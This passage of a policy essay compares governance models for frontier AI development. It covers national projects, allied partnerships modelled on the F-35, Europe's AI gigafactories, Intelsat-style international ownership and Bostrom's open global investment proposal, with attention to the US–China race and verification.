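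Thierer counts slower progress as a drawback because he thinks the United States is in a race and should win it. Someone who fears the race might welcome the delay, unless China used it to catch up. His point about regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn's observation that a commission responsible for an industry comes to identify the public's interest with that of the companies it relies on. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and decided that only abolishing it would solve the problem. A partnership has this weakness too, perhaps more than a state-owned laboratory does, because it depends on a few chosen companies and shares its profits with them. Thierer classifies equity "partnerships" as soft nationalization.

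### Why winning might not help

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race are themselves reasons against a crash programme. People who want to race must believe that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to negate its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this and act to survive. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman argue, China has good reason to stop an American project before it finishes, by sabotage or even a limited attack.

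Better security does not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace with stolen work, and if they can't, China may see force as its only remaining way to prevent American dominance. The United States could avoid this danger if China had not grasped what superintelligence means, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but chip orders and power supplies on that scale would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back from using force because it expected to win, but that implies a race too close for either side to have time for caution.

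A decisive advantage also implies sudden progress, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it was complete. Sudden progress leaves developers the least time to learn how to control the system. If they do keep control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over China.

Most of this applies no matter who owns the project. A private company or a partnership that was close to overturning the nuclear balance would be as frightening as a government laboratory in the same position, and Harris and Harris concede that a private superintelligence project would probably provoke retaliation too. Partnerships can ease China's fear only where it comes from uncertainty about what Americans are doing, or from the belief that one leader could order a surprise attack.

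Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should agree not to build superintelligence, and that such an agreement needs less trust than people think. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same.

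The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the payoff of 2 they assign to a lone victory. They set it so low because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the collapse of its democracy. An official who valued a lone American victory at 12 would race whatever China did, and two such governments would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is therefore persuasive to people who accept all three dangers, but less so to an official who believes that American engineers will keep control and American institutions will survive.

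Another of their examples shows how much the decision to build depends on confidence that the rival won't. In it, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that brought its estimate for China below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

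Inspection is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian goods and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence could meet both conditions because it would require the largest data centres and nobody relies on it yet. These conditions would be harder to meet in a partnership because its companies would train commercial models on the same chips, possibly in the same buildings. Inspections would also expose the companies' trade secrets. A dedicated government site might be simpler to inspect, which would be an advantage of a state-run project if the government let inspectors in.

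### One project or several

Forethought leans against a single Western project mainly because of the power it would concentrate. When several companies compete, each has experts who can spot a rival's misconduct and a motive to expose it. Each also has to sell good models to keep up, so the rest of the world gets access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and someone could more easily build a secret loyalty to one leader into them. It would also grow closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and would give one project much more of it than each of five.

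Designers could try to build in safeguards, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Forethought doubts that these safeguards would last, because a powerful project could abandon a policy more easily than a company can escape its competitors. The same danger would arise in a partnership that merged the leading developers into one consortium, even if it were entirely privately owned. Having several independent developers protects against this danger, and a partnership may or may not preserve them.

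Forethought finds no clear information security advantage for either a single centralized project or several separate ones. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, it would also have more staff and buildings to watch. Centralization is therefore better suited to keeping models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive to try.

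Forethought expects the difference between a well-governed and a badly governed project to matter more than the number of projects.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

The commission's appeal to the Manhattan Project assumes that AI resembles the bomb in the relevant ways. Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison, which is that a single person carries enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A state-run project would not solve this problem, since it could give the president the decision on AI too. A partnership could require both the company and the government to agree to a release, although two parties that both benefit from the release are a poor check on each other.

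The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails because the harm happens differently. A bomb does its damage when a government uses it, but many of the dangers Gibbons describes come from members of the public misusing a released model, for example to attack power grids or make biological weapons. The Manhattan Project never had to decide whether to sell its product. A secret government project could also avoid that decision, but a partnership that promises investors a return has to keep selling models, which brings back some of the commercial pressure to release them.

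Poneman observes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that governments have also lost the chance to monopolize AI, because private companies already lead the field. This is a strong objection to a state-run project, but it doesn't count against a partnership.

### The best case for centralization

The strongest argument for a single project is that ending domestic racing could improve security. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that, as far as he could guess, the company neglected security because stronger protection would slow it down in the race to AGI. A project without domestic competitors could accept that delay. It could also stop a dangerous training run with a single order, whereas each of five companies would want to know that the other four had stopped before stopping its own.

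Governments might get much of this without a merger. They could set the same security standard for every company and pay for the parts that companies can't provide. They could also require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model, as Forethought suggests. Both measures require officials who can enforce rules on some of the world's richest companies. If they can't, or if the government can protect one site properly but not five, the case for centralization becomes much stronger. Forethought lists both possibilities among the main ways its judgement could be wrong.

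But the extra security might worsen relations with China. Harris and Harris argue that defenses alone would never protect the project, and that it would need to run offensive operations against Chinese AI from its first day. A partnership that followed the same advice would be just as provocative.

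## A US-led partnership with allied governments

An American AI project worries other countries no matter who owns it, because they can't know what the US government will do with it. Belfield proposes to ease that worry by including allied governments in the project as well as companies. Belfield wrote the proposal in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025, so events have already tested some of its assumptions.

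### Members and phases

The United States would lead a group of liberal democracies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Possible corporate partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Belfield also lists three companies that dominate the chip supply. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC needs.

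The allies would contribute resources that the United States lacks or wants more of. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea account for most of the supply chain between designing a chip and installing it in a data centre. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long experience of sharing secrets with the United States. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity.

The plan has five phases:

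1. The members agree on funding, private partners and a location. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since other buyers will already have claimed the current one.
2. In a pilot project, they build a computing cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and safety tests throughout. Members then use the model online, or licensed organisations in each country receive a copy and run it under supervision.
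3. If the pilot goes well, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model. They face the same decision again every one to two years, much as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a series of ever larger machines.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers can join it, adapt its models or train smaller ones of their own. No law stops them from training a frontier model, but they can't do it without the chips.
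5. The partnership reaches agreements with rival states and becomes a site for inspections like those under arms control treaties.

China cannot join at any point. Belfield considers joint development with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of the risk of theft.

The number of competitors would not fall until the fourth phase. Before then, the partnership would add one by training frontier models alongside Google, OpenAI and other developers. Belfield says the pilot should work with the companies rather than compete with them. But a company that expected the fourth phase would have good reason to buy as many chips as possible and train its largest model while it still could.

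### The F-35 as a model

Belfield's preferred model for sharing power over AI is the F-35 fighter jet, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several countries. Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and other allies shared the cost of developing it. They joined in three tiers, which differed in how much members paid, how much technology they received, which contracts they could bid for and how soon they got their jets. CERN is a poor guide because its research has little military use, so scientists from rival countries can work there side by side.

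The American government would probably make the decisions in the AI partnership too. Belfield considers consensus and majority voting but fears that they could lead to deadlock or to the United States being outvoted. Allies would instead be able to object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit".

Allies could do little to restrain the United States by threatening to leave if it controlled the site. The cluster would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so a departing ally could hardly take its share of the chips home. It could stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines, but that would slow the next cluster without stopping a training run already under way. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American forces for their defence against China. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for allies. Britain and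 Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Belfield gives the F-35's initial research and development cost as $400 billion, which is almost certainly too high for that work alone. The figure looks like an older estimate of the total cost of developing the jet and buying every planned aircraft. The Pentagon now expects to spend $536.3 billion on both, up from $485.2 billion in a 2024 report, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). Operating the fleet into the 2080s brings the lifetime cost to about $1.93 trillion, slightly below the earlier estimate of $2.06 trillion.

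Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) that the programme was more than a decade late and $183 billion over its original estimates. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that an aircraft could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, and the share of time that it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Even so, the jet has 19 foreign customers, which supports Belfield's view that allies will accept limited control in return for access.

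A ten-year delay would hurt an AI project more, because if a new generation of clusters arrives every one to two years, the project would miss at least five generations. If the delay came before the fourth phase, private companies would overtake the project. Once the partnership controlled the best chips, the same delay would slow frontier AI and give both safety researchers and China time to catch up.

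### The price of a frontier model

Belfield argues that frontier AI will eventually cost so much that companies and governments will be pushed to share the expense. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives newer cost estimates, made by extending past trends. The table compares them with Belfield's ranges, in billions of dollars.

| | Training run, Belfield's range | Training run, newer estimate | Cluster, Belfield's range | Cluster, newer estimate |
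|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.1–1 | 0.48 | 1–10 | 3 |
| 2026 | not given | 1.15 | not given | 5.7 |
| 2028 | 1–10 | 6.6 | 10–100 | 20.6 |

The newer estimates fall inside Belfield's ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is a weak test. The training figures include hardware and electricity but not salaries, and each covers only one run, while a leading company may do several large projects in a year. Anthropic's chief executive had predicted runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the trend.

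Costs have risen roughly as Belfield expected, but the companies have kept paying them. Belfield thought that a cluster costing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company", and that a trillion-dollar one would probably need state backing. Abecassis and colleagues note that by late 2025 American companies were on course to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in a single year. Allied governments that want a say will therefore need to offer something besides money, such as chips, electricity or permission to build.

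### Ranking the alternatives

Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a national one on seven properties. A project is "legitimate" if people widely accept it as fair and its benefits spread widely, "secure" if outsiders can't steal the model, and "safe" if nobody releases the model before rigorous testing. It is "non-adversarial" if it avoids a harmful race and "peaceful" if it does not make war or instability more likely. Misuse means the developer itself uses AI to manipulate or control people, including its own citizens. The table ranks the three options from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each property. The last row, which adds up the ranks, is not from Belfield.

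| | Allied project | National project | Private project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The allied project ranks well ahead overall, but these ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. Belfield says researchers have reached no consensus on the question and that the paper does not try to settle it. The ranks also don't show the size of the gaps, since a project gets the same one-point advantage whether it is slightly or far more secure than another.

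The sum gives feasibility the same weight as each of the other six properties, although a project that never happens delivers none of them. If feasibility counts *w* times as much as each of the others, the totals (lower is better) are 15 + *w* for the private project, 14 + 2*w* for the national one and 7 + 3*w* for the allied one. The allied project ranks first until *w* reaches 4, where it ties with the private project at 19. Above 4 the private project ranks first, and above 7 the allied project ranks last.

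Relations between Washington and its allies have made the partnership's feasibility a bigger worry since 2024. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that European leaders fear foreign suppliers could "weaponize" Europe's dependence on their technology, and mentions President Trump's attacks on the EU's technology rules. Governments with these concerns may hesitate to put their AI budgets into a cluster in the United States.

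The result also depends heavily on the ranks for "non-adversarial" and "peaceful", which are based on an assumption that supporters of the partnership need to prove. If China would find the allied project the most threatening of the three, followed by the national one, the allied project drops to last on both properties, the other two each move up a place, and all three tie at 14 points. If China would fear the allied project more than a private one but less than a national one, the allied project still wins with 12 points, against 14 for the private project and 16 for the national one.

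### Would the partnership slow the race?

In computing power, the United States has the clear lead that is meant to give the partnership time for safety work. It had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with China's 231,000, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Abecassis and colleagues. An alliance that included the main suppliers of advanced chips would be hard to catch up with.

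However, a lead in chips does not guarantee a long lead in models. Abecassis and colleagues note that some openly released models trailed the best closed ones by only three months in certain abilities, and anyone in China can build on an open model. They also note that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier while spending less. A three-month lead leaves little time for additional safety work. The race models also require that the rival not see the lead itself as a disaster.

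China might well see it that way. Belfield writes that the partnership would maintain and tighten the restrictions that keep China from buying or making the best chips. He argues that a state that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or resort to coercion, which ranges from sanctions and spying to blockades and military strikes. The plan relies on China choosing to negotiate. But it would make Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory, a formal member of an American-led project with priority access to Taiwanese chips. That would give China a new reason to consider a blockade.

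Belfield argues that allies make a surprise attack harder to hide. This argument would be stronger if the president needed their agreement, but the proposal only requires Washington to consult them, and Washington could start a war without consulting anyone. Allies helped pay for the F-35, but the United States does not need their permission to send its own F-35s into battle, as it has in its war against Iran. It could also use its own copy of a jointly built model without their permission.

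The partners would be better at exposing secret training runs, since they have to share the details of each run with one another. Belfield also points out that as the partners invest more, any one of them is less likely to be able to afford a second, hidden project of the same size. But a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so an attack that uses a finished model would be much easier to hide.

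Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes how chips can be designed to start a training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, which gives each of them a veto. If the partnership's cluster used such chips, Britain or Japan could block a run it thought reckless, and China would have more reason to believe that the allies had influence. But the United States would have to give up the final say, which Belfield expects it to insist on.

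The partnership's records could reassure China more directly. Belfield would include risk assessments from before training and safety tests from before release in the edited information shared with rivals. The Americans would do the editing, so China would need a way to check that nothing important was missing. Belfield hopes to borrow methods from the START nuclear treaties, under which American and Russian inspectors monitored each other's arsenals, and to add cryptographic methods that confirm what a computing cluster is doing without revealing the model.

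Sharing exact test scores may be a mistake, because in some race models two closely matched rivals take fewer precautions once they know how close they are. A record that the tests took place, and that the developers delayed a release because of them, would reveal less about who is ahead.

The timing is harder to defend because the partnership would not offer China inspections until the fifth phase. By then China would have watched it order chips, build clusters and absorb its competitors for several years, and might have started a crash programme of its own. The members could instead notify China of large training runs from the pilot onwards, while the project was still too small to be threatening and they had fewer secrets to lose.

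### A project without the United States

Belfield briefly considers an alliance that leaves out the United States and calls it "second-best", useful to allies mainly as a threat if Washington tries to exclude them. Abecassis and colleagues make such an alliance their main proposal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published their blueprint in November 2025, and its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

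Abecassis and colleagues write for "AI bridge powers", their term for countries with good researchers, data and computers but too little of each to build frontier models alone. Such a country can buy American or Chinese AI and risk losing access in a dispute, or limit its use of foreign AI and fall behind. Openly released models only partly solve this problem, because their licences may forbid military uses and governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. Backing national champions is expensive, and countries that do so separately duplicate each other's work. Abecassis and colleagues therefore want bridge powers to pool their resources, as several European countries did to create the aircraft maker Airbus.

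The partnership would have a few main sites, and members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Governments would oversee appointed managers, who would run the project day to day without seeking consensus on everything. No single country would control it, so a surprise attack should be harder to organise than under Belfield's plan. Members with different interests would also find it harder to agree to keep the technology from non-members.

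The G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about one-fourteenth of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues accept that bridge powers can't match American spending soon and propose pursuing new methods and more reliable AI instead. They are optimistic about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California long ago and may not want to leave.

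The project would frighten China less than one that united the United States with all its allies. It would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, and, as a responsible employer, it is meant to start a "race-to-the-top" for scarce researchers. But it would add a competitor, which raises the danger in most of the race models, although a cautious public developer can sometimes lower it. The blueprint also uses some of the language of a race, promising members stronger military capabilities and warning that a "critical window of opportunity is closing".

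The US government might object to the project more than China's would. The blueprint assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. If the US government saw the project as a rival, it could block those sales, so members would still need American goodwill to carry out a plan meant to end their dependence on the United States.

### Europe's gigafactories

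Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. The plan has since grown to seven sites and slipped by at least a year. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, invited bids in July 2026 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). It planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected them to start operating within 18 months.

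The gigafactories fit the World Bank's definition of a public-private partnership better than any plan for building frontier AI does. Private consortia finance, build and run the sites, and public bodies promise to buy computing time from them. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU's purchases are capped at 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must spend at least as much as the EU. If both pay 17 percent, the public pays about a third of the equipment cost and gets a share of the computing time.

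The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories has a headline budget of €30 billion, with €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that most of that money is not guaranteed and that the chips will still come from America. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and a further €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

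Bidders have been slow to come forward. *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reported in October that none had applied and that the European Commission had moved the November deadline to 3 December. In November the deadline for one of the two groups of sites moved again, to February 2027, to give governments time to commit their share. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other companies plan to bid together to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into a single facility. Belfield prefers one location because scattered clusters are less efficient and harder to guard and inspect.

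By 2028 the gigafactories will probably be well behind the frontier. The Commission expects each to need at least €4–5 billion (roughly $5 billion), close to the estimated price of the leading cluster in 2026. On the same trend, the leading cluster in 2028 will cost four times as much. Agence Europe also reports that the sites in one group, open to Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, need only 40,000 of their 100,000 processors in the first phase.

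Rivals have little to fear from Europe's plan. The tender is public, so anyone can read how large the sites must be and how much governments will pay. Unlike Belfield's partnership, the plan does not set up a joint project to train a frontier model or let members decide together when to release one. Public buyers control their share of the computing time, and paying customers use the rest.

Some of those customers may be American. Open Future points out that the tender lets global cloud companies become anchor customers, the large early buyers that make a site commercially viable, and that its sovereignty rules may not cover their services. An American company could then train its next frontier model at a site built with European public support.

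## Shared ownership across borders: Intelsat and open global investment

Belfield's allied project would give friendly governments access to frontier AI and a right to object, but exclude China. Another way to reassure other countries is to let them own part of the enterprise. The best precedent is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global communications satellite network in the 1960s. One recent proposal would copy Intelsat for AGI. Another would sell shares in AI companies to investors everywhere, including the Chinese state, without an international body.

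### A private company with a public job

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all overseas calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned to build a satellite network, which would mainly have served the busy routes between rich countries. President Kennedy's government wanted to reach developing countries too, because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there. It also wanted a quick success in space after the Soviets launched the first astronaut in April 1961, and Americans led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concludes that Washington chose to share the network because of this competition.

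The US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, through the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*. Comsat was a for-profit company and legally not part of the government. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half of its shares, and the public could buy the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three more. The president also supervised Comsat's dealings with foreign governments. In his *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation* (1962), Kennedy told the company's founders that they were not government officers but would need to stay in close contact with government agencies.

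Foreigners could own at most a fifth of the half of the shares sold to the public, or about 10 percent of the company, and every director had to be American. So other countries needed a different way to take part.

### Votes in proportion to investment

Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Western Europe agreed to own the satellites together, at an expected cost of $200 million. Each member paid a percentage of the cost, owned the same percentage of the system and had one vote per percentage point. Forecasts of international telephone traffic determined the percentages. According to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States started with 61 percent, Britain with 8.4, and France and West Germany with 6.1 each. Comsat held the American share and managed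 the whole system.

The members tried to reach unanimous decisions. If they couldn't, a simple majority settled most matters, so the United States could outvote everyone else. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the American votes plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. The Europeans could block such a decision if they stuck together, but for several urgent matters the requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days, and the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan were then enough.

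New members could hold no more than 17 percent in total, and existing members' shares shrank proportionally to make room for them, so the American share could never fall below 50.6 percent.

Members earned a return on their investment and could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. The agreement excluded rocket technology, which can carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. This exclusion gave Washington leverage over its partners, who could not launch communications satellites themselves. A 1965 directive from President Johnson, revised in 1967 as *NSAM 338-R*, limited American help with foreign communications satellites, including launches, to uses consistent with Intelsat. That leverage weakened after the European rocket Ariane first flew in 1979.

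Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the world by 1969, about two years later than planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. To get a quick deal on favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. The permanent agreement was due to take effect by January 1970 but did so only in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent, and Comsat's time as manager ended in 1979. The United States could accept this because it had already made the choices it cared about most, such as using high-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries cheaply.

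Intelsat later lost business to fibre-optic cables and other satellite operators. The end of the Cold War also removed Washington's main political reason to support it, and in 2001 it became a private company.

### The Soviet answer

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in 1964, but it would have received 0.5 percent of the votes, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), and a member needed 1.5 percent for its own seat on the governing committee. Votes depended on international telephone calls, and most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic. Moscow also objected to the goal of a single global system, which it saw as hostile to its own satellites, and to a membership rule that excluded East Germany, North Korea, North Vietnam and communist China.

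Moscow set up a rival, Intersputnik, instead. The 1971 *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik International System* gave each member one vote and let members opt out of a decision by objecting in writing. The CIA expected this equality to mean little, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. In May 1972, Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and was still testing its first satellite, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites. Intersputnik had grown to 26 members as it approached its fiftieth anniversary, according to the newsletter *Intersputnik's New Horizons*.

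Intelsat did not end the satellite rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it was never likely to, since the Americans founded it partly to score a propaganda victory. But the rivalry did little damage, and the two governments still cooperated on practical matters without shared ownership. When they improved the "hotline" that their leaders used in a crisis, they arranged to run it through both countries' satellites. Each side would build a ground station for the other's system, and the Soviets could use Intelsat without joining it.

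China joined Intelsat in August 1977, eight months after Taiwan's withdrawal took effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). A communist government could thus accept a minority share in a system that Americans had designed, though by then the system was an established telephone network in which the American vote was limited to 40 percent.

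A second AGI project built in a hurry could endanger everyone, whereas a second satellite network posed no such danger. Armed forces could also build their own satellites and leave Intelsat to carry telephone calls and television, but the owners of an AGI project would find it harder to separate civilian from military uses.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely. China and Taiwan could both join later, with Taiwan using the name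 "Chinese Taipei", as it does at the World Trade Organization.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and then superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train models with more than 10^27 calculations elsewhere unless the project approved and could check that the model would not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. Ownership would be divided as follows:

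| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Other buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to approve a major decision.

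The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree, so any four of them could block a major decision. The draft treaty omits that condition, which could let the United States make every major decision without the support of any ally. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, or 67.5 percent of the vote.

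Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the founders with a method called secret sharing. Any six of the nine pieces, for example, would unlock the weights, but five would reveal nothing about them. This protects a stored model better than one in use, because the weights normally have to be unlocked before the model can run. Forethought admits that the US government might refuse the switches, and suggests a milder option in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy them.

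Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all trade related to AI.

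China's part of the 10 percent would be a little under 1 percent of the project, too little for a seat on the governing board, which would require more than 1 percent. China could buy more, but even the whole 23 percent would leave it well short of the third needed to block a major decision. In return for its share, China would have to give up its own frontier AI. The Soviet Union refused a similarly small share of Intelsat, even though it would have had to give up much less.

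The terms would be temporary, as Intelsat's first ones were. Members would have to replace them within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could expect a promise to replace the terms to be kept because the American lead was likely to shrink, but AGI might increase that lead.

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) considers the possibility that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. It argues that this makes temporary terms more desirable, so that members can design permanent ones with AGI's help. But if the project had that much power, nobody could force its members to share it. The paper also warns that excluded countries might steal the model or attack the project, so they would need large benefits and believable guarantees. China is unlikely to be reassured by a plan that prepares for a coalition of democracies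 to govern the world.

The proposal is an unfinished research note, and its author has since become more doubtful about it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* explains in a footnote that AI may improve itself less explosively than the author once thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Both possibilities weaken the case for such an unusual institution.

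### Shares for anyone in the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes using ordinary companies instead. He describes two versions and does not choose between them. In one, a single company, AGI Corp, sells shares on a stock exchange. Savers, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for each country. In the other, several such companies compete, much as AI companies do now.

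The country where the company is based would still regulate it. The US government, for example, could block a dangerous product, halt development until the company met safety standards, or insist on vetting staff to keep out spies. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make these promises more believable, the company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, where the government could not easily seize them.

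Bostrom thinks investors are more likely to trust property law, which is old and familiar, than rules invented for AGI. He also wants powerful people in many countries to own shares, so that they would personally lose money if a government seized the company. Multinational firms in unstable countries sometimes take on prominent local families as partners for a similar reason.

Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than a national project. An American state project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. Even if every American had an equal stake, its ownership would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. Ownership of the world's shares scores slightly better, at about 0.90 to 0.92. The many people who own no shares would gain nothing directly, although some might benefit through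 taxes, pension funds or charities.

Bostrom compares the model with three historical ones:

| Model | Owners | Who pays | Main drawbacks, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Taxpayers | Excludes the rest of the world and could concentrate extreme power in a security agency |
| CERN | Several governments | Taxpayers | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies with staff from many countries |
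| Intelsat | Mainly governments, in proportion to investment and use | Members, who expect a return | Needs a treaty, and offers AI companies only contract work |
| Open global investment | Investors anywhere | Mostly private investors | May seem less legitimate than an official body, and most tax goes to the host country |

None of these models would stop other countries from starting their own projects. A worldwide monopoly would need a further agreement, and Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its projects in favor of an intergovernmental body than an American company.

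### What could be ready in time

The strongest argument for Bostrom's model is that it could start quickly. The companies, stock exchanges and laws already exist, and Alphabet and Meta have long been publicly traded. Intelsat took two years to get from the American law to an international agreement, even though one country was far ahead, few governments took part in the talks, and they left the hardest questions for later. If AGI is only a few years away, a treaty could arrive too late.

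Rapid progress would also leave governments little time to write new rules. Bostrom compares AI development at that stage to a military campaign, which depends more on commanders' judgement than on regulations. Officials might need to work inside the company, oversee it continuously or form a full public-private partnership with it. But this would make foreign investors more nervous, because a government so closely involved with the company could easily take control of it.

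The model's protections for those investors would also take time to establish. Congress would have to make it harder to seize the company, officials would have to approve investment from countries they distrust, and diplomats would have to negotiate any treaty. A company could sell shares within months, but a Chinese buyer would at first have little more protection than it has today.

### Would shares reassure China?

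Bostrom accepts that shares would not persuade rivals to abandon their own AI projects today. Shares might still make those projects smaller or less urgent. A national project or a company closed to foreigners would offer China even less. If everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous, the prospect of a share in the profits might help persuade a rival to stop.

To change both sides' incentives, Americans would also need shares in Chinese AI companies. With the odds from the earlier profit-sharing example, a 20 percent stake in the American company would give China a reason to work safely if the Americans did. But if the Americans owned nothing in China's project, they would still gain by racing, and China would then gain by racing too.

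China would also have to get permission to buy the shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign buyers from taking control of a US company, and sometimes from buying a large minority stake. It can also limit foreign investors' votes and access to information. Under current policy, the United States would almost certainly not allow a Chinese state fund to buy 20 percent of a leading AI developer, and few politicians would want to defend a change.

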